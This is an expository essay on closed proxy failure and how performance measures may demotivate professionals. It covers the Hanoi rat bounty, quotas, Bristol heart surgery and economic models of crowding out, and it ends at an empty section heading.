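# Closed proxy failure and the demotivation of the people being measured

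## What closed proxy failure is, and what harm lies beyond it

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal. Ministries use test scores as a proxy for education, universities use citation counts for good research, and hospitals use patient numbers for good care. Closed proxy failure occurs when a proxy becomes a worse guide to its goal because people are pursuing the proxy. The idea is older than the term, and most people know it as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on audit in universities. In education, much the same observation is called Campbell's law.

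John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argued that these laws and their many counterparts in management, ecology and machine learning describe the same mechanism, which they named proxy failure. The journal published the article with 20 commentaries and, in 2024, a reply to the commentators. In the reply, Oliver Braganza and colleagues distinguished open from closed proxy failure. They also remarked, in a single sentence, that proxies can do further harm by demotivating the people whose work they measure.

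### Four terms and a bounty on rats

In the spring of 1902, the French colonial government of Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. The catchers brought in exponentially growing numbers of corpses, yet the population underground seemed no smaller. The corpses became a nuisance, so officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to all residents at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in, but people began to notice live rats without tails in the city. Presumably the hunters had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless stock and the rat population surged. John and colleagues take the story from a 2003 article by the historian Michael Vann.

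They use it to define four terms. The regulator is whoever pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others, here the colonial government. The goal is what the regulator wants to bring about, here fewer rats. The agents are those the regulator rewards or selects, at first professional rat catchers and later anyone with a tail to sell. The proxy is the measure the regulator uses in place of the goal, at first corpses and later tails. In the cases that matter for demotivation, the agent is a person at work, such as a teacher, doctor or scientist, and the regulator is a ministry, manager or research funder.

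The government could not reward the goal directly, because nobody could keep up a continuous census of rats in the sewers. Even with a census, it could not have told which resident deserved the credit for a fall in the total, and everyone would have had a reason to leave the work to the neighbours. Tails are what Braganza and his co-authors call legible, meaning that an outsider can count them and compare one person's pile with another's. They name two more limits on any regulator. No official can foresee everything that people will do to obtain a tail. And a regulator who has to decide whom to pay, hire or promote must rank the candidates, which in the end requires a single scale. So abolishing proxies is rarely an option. In an interview for his own university, the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza said that proxies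 are simply unavoidable in practice.

The trouble starts when the regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents and there are several ways to produce the proxy, some of which do nothing for the goal. Hanoi's rat bounty met both conditions. It paid one cent per tail, however the seller had obtained it. Killing a rat and handing over its tail served both the proxy and the goal, as the officials intended. Blocking up a drain would have served the goal but earned nothing. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat earned the cent without reducing the rat population, while farming rats earned the cent and made the problem worse. John and colleagues observe that the actions which raise only the proxy often seem to be the easier ones, and agents look for easy actions once the proxy is rewarded. A later preprint, *Understanding Proxy Failure*, calls such actions shortcuts.

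"Failure" is a matter of degree here. The paper compares the term with "market failure", which economists use for markets that still function to some extent. It also stresses that pressure towards failure does not always lead to failure. A firm with misleading internal targets loses money, and in the worst case goes bankrupt, so its managers have a strong reason to notice and fix them. Where the regulator faces few constraints of its own, failure can last and spread, and the paper gives some social institutions as an example. Ministries of health and research funders seem to belong in this group, since misleading targets don't put them out of business.

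### Open and closed failure

The 2023 article dealt only with proxies that get worse when they are pursued. Several commentators then gave examples of proxies that were bad for other reasons, and John and colleagues responded by distinguishing open from closed proxy failure. In open proxy failure, the proxy is a poor guide to the goal for reasons unrelated to its pursuit. In closed proxy failure, the pursuit itself makes the proxy worse. The rat tails in Hanoi were a closed failure, because paying for them made them a worse measure of the rat population. The failure would have been open if the officials had paid nobody and judged the population by the number of rats they saw in the street at noon, since most rats stay underground by day.

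The two call for opposite responses. When a proxy fails openly, relying on it more heavily may help the regulator to reach the goal; when it fails in the closed way, heavier reliance tends to make matters worse. The authors' main illustration is a dispute about quotas. Konrad Szocik's commentary criticised quotas for women and minorities as proxies for ending sexism and racism: quotas in a few Western institutions do nothing for women elsewhere in the world, and they tend to benefit a small and unrepresentative part of the group in question. The reply was that these are open failures. If a measure does no good in places where nobody applies it, the natural conclusion is to apply it in more places. But the authors granted that quotas might also fail in the closed way, if colleagues dismissed the people appointed as having got there without merit, or if a filled quota gave everyone the illusion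 that the job was done. In that event a stricter quota would deepen the problem. (On the evidence overall, they thought that quotas do help.)

In an open failure, the link between proxy and goal is weak, but nobody's behaviour is weakening it further, so putting more weight on the proxy can still advance the goal a little. In a closed failure, putting more weight on the proxy weakens the link. However, the authors report the common view that higher stakes increase the pressure on proxy and goal to diverge. A regulator who responds to an open failure by relying more on the proxy raises the stakes, and may cause a closed failure as well. The advice to rely more on the proxy therefore looks safest where agents have few shortcuts available.

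Real cases can also be hard to classify as open or closed. In another of the commentaries, Wendy Higgins and colleagues complained that psychologists routinely accept test scores as measures of a mental trait without adequate evidence that the scores capture it. If the goal is to understand the trait, this is an open failure, because psychologists' wish to understand it does not damage the score. If the goal is to communicate valid measures in journals, the failure starts to look closed, because competition for space in print favours short, legible scores and crowds out difficult questions about what they mean. John and colleagues accept that the same scores can fit both descriptions, and say that a claim of proxy failure always depends on which regulator, agent and goal one has in mind. On this view, even a severe loss is not a proxy failure if it affects nobody's chosen goal.

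### The sentence about demotivation

In the part of the reply that deals with remedies, the authors recommend drawing on what agents already want to do. They suggest that professionals may take a proxy as an insult, and conclude that using proxies can do "harm beyond the harm to the goal", namely that "it can demotivate the agents". In the same sentence, they identify the harm to the goal as what they had called closed proxy failure. Demotivation is therefore a further harm, not a type of closed proxy failure or another name for it.

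Proxy failure and demotivation can each occur without the other. Nothing in the Hanoi story suggests that the residents had ever enjoyed killing rats for the public good, so the proxy could fail without demotivating anyone. Conversely, a hospital might log a nurse's work minute by minute, with perfect accuracy and no shortcut open to her. The log would still accurately measure what the hospital wants to know, but she might come to dread her shifts because of it.

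The reply gives very little evidence for the sentence. The surrounding passage cites *The Tyranny of Metrics*, a 2018 book by the historian Jerry Muller, but doesn't elaborate. There is somewhat more in the 2023 article, which notes in its pages on economics that external rewards can undermine workers' morale and human wellbeing more generally. Its conclusion predicts that teachers and doctors under ever closer management will lose "both the time and the will" to do the parts of their job that are hard to measure. These statements also rest on other people's work rather than new data.

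The phrase about time and will also conflates two things that should be kept separate. A doctor who spends her evenings filling in forms has lost time, but she may be as devoted to her patients as ever. Braganza told the University of Bonn that his father, who worked in a hospital for many years, watched with dismay as administrative staff grew in proportion to medical staff and paperwork took time away from treating patients. That loss of time may well occur in many hospitals, but it is poor evidence that measurement reduces motivation, since a doctor whose motivation had not changed would make the same complaint. Lost time also has a different remedy, such as hiring a clerk or using better software.

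Demotivation matters for two separate reasons. One is that it is bad for the agent. A teacher who no longer looks forward to her lessons is worse off, even if her pupils learn exactly as much as before. The reply leans toward this reason when it favours intrinsic motivation because it lets the agent be "a free agent, rather than an entity to be controlled". Data on pupils or patients can't show whether this kind of harm has occurred, so finding out requires asking people about their working lives.

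The other reason is that discouraged people do less, or do it worse, and outcomes suffer. Some of those outcomes are part of the regulator's goal, but others are not, because the regulator never thought to include them. For example, an experienced doctor might leave the profession before retirement, or stop taking an hour to show a junior colleague how to break bad news. A hospital can meet its goal for this year's patients while both of these things happen. Closed proxy failure concerns only the regulator's goal, so by definition it excludes these losses, and a study that measures only whether the goal suffered will miss them.

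Closed proxy failure and demotivation are harder to separate when discouragement damages the goal itself. Progress toward the goal then falls while the proxy stays the same, and an observer could reasonably say that the proxy has become a worse guide. The mechanisms still differ, because in ordinary closed failure the agent moves effort from work the proxy does not measure to work it does, whereas a demotivated agent withdraws effort altogether.

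### A clinician with ten units of effort

An invented example shows the difference. A clinician has 10 units of effort to spend. The hospital's statistics record some of her work, such as completed check-ups, and each unit of effort on that work is worth 1 to her patients. They don't record the rest, such as listening to someone with a vague complaint or rechecking an odd test result, and each unit of effort there is worth 2. If *m* is measured effort and *u* is unmeasured effort, the value of her work is *m* + 2*u*, but the proxy measures only *m*.

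| Situation | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Total effort | Value to patients | Proxy reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proxy | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| With the proxy | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| With the proxy, and she loses heart | 7 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Before the hospital rewards check-ups, she puts 4 units of effort into them and 6 into her other work, which counts double, so the value is 4 + 12 = 16. Once the reward begins, she moves three units to check-ups without changing her total effort. The split becomes 7 and 3, and the value drops to 7 + 6 = 13, while the proxy rises from 4 to 7. This is an example of closed proxy failure, because her pursuit of the proxy raises it while lowering the value it stands for.

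Now suppose that the arrangement also discourages her. She keeps up the 7 units that the hospital rewards but reduces the rest from 3 units to 1, and the value falls to 9. In this example discouragement lowers the value more than diversion did, by 4 points against 3, although it involves fewer units of effort. This is because each unit she withdrew lost its full value of 2, whereas each unit she diverted still did some good in its new place, for a net loss of 1.

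The proxy reads 7 in both of the later cases. A manager who sees only the statistics cannot tell the clinician who has rearranged her priorities from the one who has given up on half her job. To detect the second loss, the hospital would need information from outside the proxy, for instance from patients, colleagues or the clinician herself.

The numbers are made up, and the result depends on which part of her work the discouraged clinician cuts back. If she had withdrawn the two units from her check-ups, the split would be 5 and 3, the value 11 and the proxy reading 5. The loss would be smaller, and the manager would see it. The example also assumes that the proxy discourages her. A clinician who felt that the hospital was at last noticing her work might instead find two extra units of effort and put them into the unmeasured part. Her split would then be 7 and 5, worth 17, which is more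 than she achieved before the proxy. Knowing which reaction to expect requires evidence about how people respond.

### Crowding out, and where the idea stops applying

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do the work for its own sake or for the good it does. An extrinsic incentive is a reward or penalty from outside the work, such as a bonus, a ranking or the threat of dismissal. Crowding out is a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an extrinsic incentive or outside control. John and colleagues use the term and cite Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen's 2001 survey of what economists call motivation crowding theory.

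Crowding out weakens intrinsic motivation, but it does not necessarily reduce effort. A bonus for check-ups gives the clinician a new reason to do them even as it weakens the old one, and if the bonus adds more motivation than it removes, she will do more check-ups than before. But it gives her no new reason to do her unmeasured work, so nothing offsets any loss of intrinsic motivation there. This is why, in the example, she withdraws effort from the unmeasured work. A sceptic should question the assumption that discouragement spreads from the rewarded task to the rest of her job. If she stopped caring about check-ups for their own sake but cared about her patients as much as ever, the bonus would make up for the lost motivation and the further harm to patients would not arise. Formal models of effort under a proxy depend on assumptions of this kind.

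Extrinsic incentives can supply missing motivation as well as displace existing motivation. The 2023 article points out that employees may have little motivation to serve an organisation's goals unless they face incentives that are close in time, fairly certain and personally relevant.

They also limit the remark about demotivation, since proxy failure in their sense can occur without people. Peahens choose mates by tail size, and tails grow past the point of usefulness. An embryo floods its mother with a hormone that she uses to judge whether it is viable. A drug triggers the brain's signal for value without delivering anything of value. A machine-learning system can score well on its objective and miss what its designers wanted. In most of the non-human cases, they say, it often makes no sense to speak of intrinsic incentives towards the regulator's goal. A peacock, for example, has no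 commitment to the next generation's fitness that a peahen's preferences could weaken. Closed proxy failure is thus very general, whereas demotivation mainly affects people, and only those who cared about the goal to begin with.

That last condition also excludes a good deal of human work. The reply concedes that the agent and the regulator may have no goals in common, that most economists start from that assumption, and that some jobs will get done only for an outside reward, even if proxy failures result. A clinician might do 3 units of measured work and 1 of unmeasured before any proxy is introduced, for a value of 5. If the hospital's statistics push her to 7 and 1, the value rises to 9, which is a large improvement for her patients, although 9 was the low point for the colleague who lost heart.

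## The argument from trust and professional judgement

The claim that proxies demotivate people rests on a short argument about trust. John and colleagues make it in a few lines, and it is easier to test when written out in steps:

1. Professionals already want the goal. Doctors want their patients to recover, and scientists want to do good science.
2. A regulator who imposes a proxy withdraws trust in their decisions.
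3. Doing so implies that they would not otherwise do good work.
4. They respond by caring less.

The authors treat the lost trust and the implied accusation as a single insult, which they say regulators rarely notice they are giving. They then move directly to demotivation. They cite David Haig, a Harvard evolutionary biologist who wrote one of the commentaries, on the importance of being trusted, and Jerry Muller on the motives of professionals.

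Haig claims that a person's power to make decisions that others must accept on trust is a measure of her agency. Someone who is called to account is like an untrusted subject before a suspicious sovereign. On this view, a proxy lowers a professional's standing even if it takes none of her time or money. But Haig doesn't say that people who lose standing work less.

Haig's own example also shows how trust can harm the people being assessed. He grades students and wants to keep his freedom of judgement, while the students he describes as less able want detailed rubrics that would oblige him to justify each grade. Administrators judge the teachers by student evaluations, so teachers and students trade good grades for good evaluations and the grades lose their meaning. Haig is an agent when the administrators assess him, but he is the regulator when he assesses his students. The more they have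 to take his grades on trust, the more exposed they are to any prejudice or carelessness on his part. He accepts that there is a trade-off, since criteria that are easy to read give agents more room for corruption but leave regulators with less.

Muller criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief that standardised numbers can and should replace judgement based on experience, and that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to those numbers. In an article adapted from *The Tyranny of Metrics*, Muller (2018) concluded that it often leads to demoralisation. In an essay for the magazine Aeon, he explains that people have to pursue narrow goals set by others who may not understand the work, they no longer choose which problems to solve, and the work gets duller. Even a target that insults no one, set by a respected colleague with the best intentions, can make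 a job tedious.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill was more concerned with how targets affect the purpose of a job. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), she argued that each profession has a proper aim, such as teaching pupils or caring for patients, which cannot be reduced to meeting targets. Over the previous two decades, British governments had imposed league tables, audits and performance indicators on public services. In theory these made professionals answerable to the public, but O'Neill thought that in practice professionals answered to regulators, government departments and funders. She believed that many of them felt the new system distorted their proper aims and damaged their pride and integrity. In her view, it bred suspicion and low morale, and might eventually make professionals cynical, which would give the public good reason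 to mistrust them.

### Whether professionals want what the regulator wants

A review of Muller's book in The New Atlantis describes a professional ethos of specialised knowledge, control over one's own work, responsibility towards colleagues, a high regard for intrinsic rewards, and a commitment to put clients' interests above cost. Much of this supports the idea that professionals already want the goal. But the last item means that even a devoted professional may not want quite what the regulator wants. A surgeon may want her patient to stay in hospital for another week when the ministry wants the bed for someone else. Both want good care, but the ministry has to provide it for everyone out of a fixed budget. Responsibility towards colleagues can also conflict with the goal when a colleague's work is poor.

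A more basic objection is that economists usually assume agents don't share the regulator's goal. Mihnea Moldoveanu's commentary on the article by John and colleagues illustrates this with a salesperson, whose attitude to the company plays no part in the analysis. Her commission is 10% on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on anything above that. She expects to sell $4 million in a year. She earns $400,000 if she closes $1 million of sales each quarter, but $650,000 if she arranges to close them all in the same quarter. The company then pays an extra $250,000 for the same sales, and its revenue becomes more erratic, which lowers its value.

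Moldoveanu argues that regulators hire agents because the agents are better at the task, and that this advantage also lets them outwit any scheme the regulator designs. Defenders of professional judgement start from the same gap in expertise. They infer that a ministry should leave medicine to doctors, because doctors know more about it. If Moldoveanu is right, the ministry would also struggle to notice if the doctors were serving themselves. The gap in expertise therefore cannot settle whether to leave medicine to doctors, because that depends on what the doctors want.

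John and colleagues, who concede that some jobs need outside rewards, think intrinsic motivation matters particularly in parenting, medicine and science. But a single profession or ward can contain both devoted and indifferent people. Suppose a hospital employs some clinicians like the devoted one imagined earlier, whose value to patients fell from 16 to 9 when the proxy diverted and discouraged her, and some like her indifferent colleague, whose value rose from 5 to 9. Patients lose 7 for each devoted clinician and gain 4 for each indifferent one, so the losses and gains cancel out if 4 in 11 clinicians (about 36%) are devoted. If the proxy diverted the devoted clinicians without discouraging them, patients would lose only 3 for each, and the losses and gains would cancel out at 4 in 7 (about 57%). In a hospital where half the clinicians are devoted, the proxy would therefore harm patients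 overall if it discouraged those clinicians, but help if it only diverted them.

In another commentary, Burns argued that a proxy is likely to fail when a regulator uses it to impose goals on agents who have the means to resist. Doctors who share the hospital's goals have less reason to game its measures, so closed proxy failure should be milder among them. But they also have more intrinsic motivation to lose, so closed proxy failure and demotivation may tend to affect different workforces.

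### What a measure tells the person measured

Muller doesn't think every measure withdraws trust. He separates data that practitioners use to improve their own work from data that outsiders use to reward and punish them. One of his favourable examples, as the London Review of Books recounts it, is an American project on infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors insert into a large vein in the neck or chest. The project gave hospitals comparative infection rates and a checklist of five procedures, and infections fell drastically. Muller thinks it succeeded because it worked with doctors' professional ethos and their wish for their peers' approval, and did not threaten to punish them for missing a target. That is plausible, but the fall in infections doesn't confirm it, since the checklist might have worked just as well with penalties attached.

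The example does show that a regulator can doubt someone's work without doubting her motives. A doctor who receives a checklist may conclude that her hospital thinks she could forget a step. If the hospital pays her a bonus for each step, she may conclude that it thinks she wouldn't bother without the money. Only the bonus implies that doctors don't really want to help their patients, which is the insult John and colleagues describe. The trust argument therefore applies better to rewards and penalties than to measurement itself.

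A measure can also limit the power of the person who applies it. Haig notes that people often justify objective metrics by saying that subjective impressions are untrustworthy, and he agrees that such impressions are often unjust. A nurse whose manager promotes his friends may welcome a published criterion, even a crude one. It restricts the manager's discretion more than hers, and she could reasonably take it as a sign that the hospital means to treat her fairly.

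The *London Review of Books* critic was less charitable about managers' intentions, arguing that the immediate practical aim of performance indicators is mainly to catch slackers. Because the standard is comparative, someone will always be at the bottom, and once the weakest performer has gone, the next weakest takes his place. An organisation that did its job well with a few people coasting may end up with everyone under surveillance and nobody "getting away" with anything. If staff see their hospital's statistics this way, they may well feel accused, whatever the manager who introduced them intended.

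### From insult to indifference

Even if a proxy insults professionals, it won't necessarily make them care less about their work. A doctor who is angry with the ministry has no obvious reason to care less about her patients. She might protest, resign, or work harder to prove the ministry wrong. The argument succeeds only if her resentment spreads from the ministry to her patients. Laboratory experiments on distrust examine part of this step, but neither Haig's remarks on agency nor O'Neill's lectures establish it.

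O'Neill presented her account of morale as her own impression of what many professionals felt, and described a slide into cynicism only as a possibility. Elsewhere in the lectures she argued that where people have a choice, their actions are a better guide to trust than their words. Britons told pollsters that they didn't trust hospital consultants, yet wanted operations and were cross when hospitals delayed them. She was less strict when she cited growing reports of mistrust as a sign that the new accountability was failing. By her stricter standard, a teacher's complaints about targets are weak evidence that she has stopped caring, particularly if she still stays late to help a struggling pupil, though they are much better evidence that she is unhappy.

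Muller does point to behaviour, arguing that organisations obsessed with metrics drive out staff with initiative. Teachers move from public schools to private and charter schools, engineers leave large corporations for boutique firms, and government employees become consultants. However, he gives no figures, and people change jobs for many reasons. A teacher who moves to another school to teach as she thinks best has kept her motivation, so she is not an example of crowding out, even though her old school is worse off. Muller also sees something healthy in such moves.

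The reaction may also depend on whether people think a rule is fair. In his commentary, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols described a 2010 experiment in which participants could earn undeserved money by misreporting the result of a coin flip. He wrote that they cheated because they saw the experimenter's instructions as an arbitrary imposition, and that they did not cheat when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. The experiment suggests that regulators have some control over how agents respond, although it concerns cheating rather than loss of interest in the work.

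### The surgeons at Bristol

The case for outside measurement is strongest where professionals have failed to deal with bad work by their colleagues. One such failure, the Bristol heart babies scandal, was part of the background to O'Neill's lectures. BBC Radio 4's *Trust*, in which she returned to the subject eight years later, lists it among the events behind the apparent crisis of trust in British institutions. Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had operated on children's hearts with poor results for years. *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of the public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, found that more babies died after open-heart surgery there in the early 1990s than one would have expected at a typical English unit. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had noticed the problem and collected his own figures, but the hospital was slow to act on his warnings. Nobody outside the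 hospital had clear responsibility for checking the quality of the surgery.

The inquiry described the staff as dedicated and well motivated, but found that some of them lacked insight into their own performance. So professionals can sincerely want to achieve the goal and still do poor work, and their sincerity may make it harder for colleagues to challenge them. The parents at Bristol needed to know about the surgeons' results as well as their motives, and the trust argument deals only with motives.

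The Bristol case supports only some kinds of outside measurement, though. Comparing hospitals' death rates and investigating those with the highest would have addressed the problem without paying individual surgeons for results or ranking them. Public rankings can also do harm. Muller reports that when New York State published death rates for individual heart surgeons, the rates fell, but some surgeons declined to operate on high-risk patients, who were then not counted in the figures.

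O'Neill also wanted to keep accountability, but in a form she called intelligent accountability, in which professionals give an account of their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. Moldoveanu similarly suggests that regulators hire former agents, who know the tricks that agents use. Bristol shows why the judges need to be independent as well as expert. The hospital had plenty of experts, but they had to judge their own colleagues.

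### Staying keen on the wrong thing

Some people respond to a proxy with more enthusiasm because they come to want the proxy itself. The sociologist Robert Merton described a version of this in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organisations train officials to follow rules strictly because the rules serve some purpose. In time, an official may come to value following the rules for its own sake, even where it defeats that purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. If anything, his official is too conscientious, rather than lazy or disaffected.

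Muller uses "goal displacement" more loosely than Merton, applying it to anyone who concentrates on a measure at the expense of unmeasured goals because a job or a pay rise depends on it. His best-known example is teaching to the test. But a teacher may drill her pupils for a test she despises, and in Merton's sense her goal has been displaced only if she comes to think that good test results are the purpose of teaching.

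The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a closely related process value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning. For example, a man takes up walking for his health and ends up caring mainly about his step count. Merton wrote about officials and their rules, but value capture can happen to anyone who watches a score, including people whom nobody pays or supervises. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores that are enjoyable in games can be so deadening in institutions. A player can adopt a game's goal and drop it when the game ends, but a measure that decides someone's career is harder to drop.

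Value capture and demotivation can leave patients about equally badly off. If the devoted clinician came to care only about check-ups, she would put all 10 units of her effort into them, and the value to patients would be 10. When she lost heart, the value was 9. But the proxy would be 10 in the first case and 7 in the second, and she would probably describe her job very differently in the two cases.

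To tell the two apart, an observer could look at what she does after she meets her target, how she talks about the measure, and what happens when the reward stops. The table also includes the clinician who has moved effort to the measured work but cares as much as ever. The entries are expectations based on the definitions, not findings.

| What to look for | Diverted, but still devoted | Demotivated | Value captured |
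|---|---|---|---|
| Effort after she meets the target | Turns to unmeasured work | Does as little as she can | Keeps raising the score |
| Attitude to the measure | Sees it as a nuisance | Resents it, or no longer cares | Takes pride in a high score |
| The reward stops, but the hospital still publishes the score | Returns to her old priorities | Does less measured work and neglects the rest | Keeps pursuing the score |

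Stopping the reward while still publishing the score is the most revealing of these tests. It removes the outside reason for pursuing the proxy but leaves any attachment to it in place. The test isn't conclusive, because a published score can still affect a clinician's reputation, and she may continue the extra check-ups out of habit.

Milind Watve, another commentator, argued that in academic science the proxy has begun to replace the goal, so that publications and grants count as success even when a field makes no real progress. John and colleagues replied that this process is incomplete, since so many scientists object to it. Someone who complains that citation counts distort science still has an idea of good science to compare them with.

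## Models of effort under a proxy

A proxy can lead people to neglect unmeasured work even if nobody takes it as an insult. The standard explanation is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

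Both sides could be right, because pay affects how hard a teacher works and what she works on. The outcome depends on whether one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier for her. If an hour of drilling leaves her too tired to lead a good discussion, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores draws effort away from discussion. If preparing one lesson makes the other easier, the tasks are complements, and the same bonus improves both.

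In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for a unit of measured work, if the teacher doesn't mind risk, equals the value of that unit minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 3 to the pupils and displaces half an hour of discussion, which is worth 4 an hour. The best bonus is then 3 − 2 = 1. If drilling displaced a full hour of discussion, the best bonus would be 3 − 4 = −1, and the school should discourage drilling even though it does the pupils some good. For a teacher who dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero, because test scores are partly luck and the bonus ties her income to them.

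Most earlier models assumed that people do nothing without incentive pay, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. In their model, a small bonus for one task can draw all of a worker's effort away from the others if the tasks compete completely, meaning that only the total time matters to her. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. When the head teacher asks for 25 hours of basic skills and 15 of discussion, she does as asked. If the school then adds a small bonus for test scores, she spends all 40 hours drilling basic skills, because discussion doesn't raise her pay. If pupils learn nothing worthwhile without some discussion, the school would do better with no bonus at all, however accurate the tests are. Few real teachers would respond so sharply, since most of them prefer some lessons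 to others, so this is best read as a limiting case.

Nobody in this model loses motivation, so a study finding that teachers dropped discussion after a bonus was introduced would not show that they had come to care less.

### Crowding out by itself

To see what crowding out does alone, it helps to remove the competition between tasks. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. An agent chooses measured effort *m* and unmeasured effort *u* to maximise

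*bm* + θ(*m* + *u*) − (*m*² + *u*²)/2

The regulator pays her *b* for each unit of measured effort. Measured and unmeasured effort serve the goal equally, and θ is the strength of her intrinsic motivation to serve it. The last term is the disutility of her effort. Extra measured work doesn't make unmeasured work any harder, so a reward for one cannot draw effort from the other.

She adds effort to each task until the burden of the next unit equals its benefit to her. For measured effort, the next unit has a burden of *m* and a benefit of *b* + θ, so she chooses *m* = *b* + θ. For unmeasured effort, the next unit has a burden of *u* and a benefit of only θ, so she chooses *u* = θ. The value to the goal is *m* + *u* = *b* + 2θ. If θ never changed, any reward would help, because it would increase measured effort and leave unmeasured effort unchanged.

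Now suppose that the reward erodes her motivation, so that θ = θ₀ − *cb*. Here θ₀ is her motivation without a reward, and *c* is the motivation she loses per unit of reward. Substituting this into the results above gives:

- Measured effort: *m* = θ₀ + (1 − *c*)*b*
- Unmeasured effort: *u* = θ₀ − *cb*
- Goal value: *m* + *u* = 2θ₀ + (1 − 2*c*)*b*

The reward adds *b* to the measured person's reasons for doing one task, but the lost motivation subtracts *cb* from her reasons for doing each of the two tasks. A larger reward therefore raises the proxy if *c* is below 1 and lowers the goal value if *c* is above 1/2. When *c* is between 1/2 and 1, the regulator sees an improvement while the goal value falls.

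The table takes θ₀ = 1 and a reward of *b* = 0.5.

| Motivation lost per unit of reward (*c*) | Measured effort (the proxy) | Unmeasured effort | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

With *c* = 0.8, the proxy rises from 1 to 1.1, unmeasured effort drops to 0.6, and the goal value falls from 2 to 1.7. This happens without anyone gaming the proxy or moving effort from one task to the other. Such moderate crowding out is harder to detect than the crowding out at *c* = 1.2, where the damage is greater but the proxy falls too, so the regulator would probably notice.

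The agent also ends up worse off by her own measure. The expression she maximises equals 1 without a reward and about 0.79 with the reward and *c* = 0.8, even though she collects 0.55 in payments. The comparison is disputable because her preferences have changed, but it illustrates the idea that a bonus can leave someone richer and less satisfied.

The threshold of 1/2 holds only if the two kinds of work are equally valuable. For the clinician described earlier, each unit of unmeasured effort was worth twice as much to patients. If she also cares about it twice as much, she chooses *u* = 2θ, and the goal value *m* + 2*u* becomes *b* + 5θ. The reward then does net harm once *c* exceeds 1/5. Even a little crowding out can therefore make a reward harmful when the most valuable parts of a job are unmeasured.

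This assumes that the loss of motivation spreads evenly to the whole job. If a bonus for check-ups reduces motivation only for check-ups, *u* stays at θ₀, the goal value is 2θ₀ + (1 − *c*)*b*, and the proxy and the goal rise or fall together. If instead a fraction *s* of the loss spreads to the unmeasured work and *c* is 0.8, the goal value falls only when *s* is more than 1/4.

### Why a reward might lower motivation

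The algebra assumes a loss of motivation, whereas Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, derived one from the behaviour of fully rational people. In their model, whoever offers the reward knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is, and the worker treats the offer as a clue.

Suppose a hospital asks a clinician to run a new kind of clinic. She values the good it would do at 5. The burden of the work is 3 for her if it is pleasant and 7 if it is tedious. The hospital has run such clinics before, so it knows which it will be. It offers her a bonus of 3. If hospitals pay bonuses mainly for tedious clinics, she will infer that this is one of them. She still accepts, because 5 + 3 is more than 7. But if the hospital later withdraws the bonus, she will want to stop, because 5 is less than 7.

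A hospital that knows such clinics are dull has reason to expect that the worker may have heard this from friends, so it pays extra to overcome her doubts instead of saving the money and letting her assume the best. The extra pay then confirms her doubts, which Bénabou and Tirole call the trust effect. They prove that a larger reward still makes her more likely to do the task now, but lastingly lowers her opinion of it. Similarly, if the hospital's private knowledge is about her ability, she may take a bonus as a sign that her manager doubts she will succeed.

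This differs from the algebra above, in which motivation returns to θ₀ as soon as the regulator stops paying. Here the worker has learned something that she doesn't forget when the reward ends. A regulator that offers a bonus for a year and then drops it could end up with less effort than if it had never offered one.

The argument holds only if the person offering the reward knows something the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer the reward when the news is bad. If managers gave bonuses mainly to people they thought highly of, a bonus would be good news and would raise motivation, which economists call crowding in. Bénabou and Tirole expect the gap in knowledge to matter more in education and new occupations than in fairly standardised jobs. By the same logic, the gap should matter more for trainees than for senior staff. A surgeon with 20 years' experience is unlikely to learn from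 a ministry how pleasant surgery is, so this explanation does not fit the experienced professionals in the trust argument well.

In their model, managers offer the largest rewards where they expect the most reluctance. A researcher who compares workplaces may then find less effort where rewards are higher and conclude that the rewards reduced it, even though effort would have been lower without them.

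The insult that John and colleagues described concerns what the regulator thinks of the worker, rather than what it knows about the work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, include this among four ways incentives might change people's motives. Imposing an incentive may reveal selfish intentions or a belief that the workers are lazy. It may also signal that the situation is commercial, so that people feel free to set aside their ethical concerns. It may reduce their sense of acting from choice. Over time, it may affect how they acquire new preferences. Only the first of these requires the worker to draw conclusions about whoever set the incentive, so a hospital could avoid any appearance of distrust and still lose some goodwill.

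Economists usually assume that incentives and motives such as altruism or ethical commitment act separately, so that a bonus has the same effect on a devoted worker as on an indifferent one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found that this assumption often failed. When it did, incentives more often weakened these motives (crowding out) than strengthened them (crowding in).

### The presence of a reward and its size

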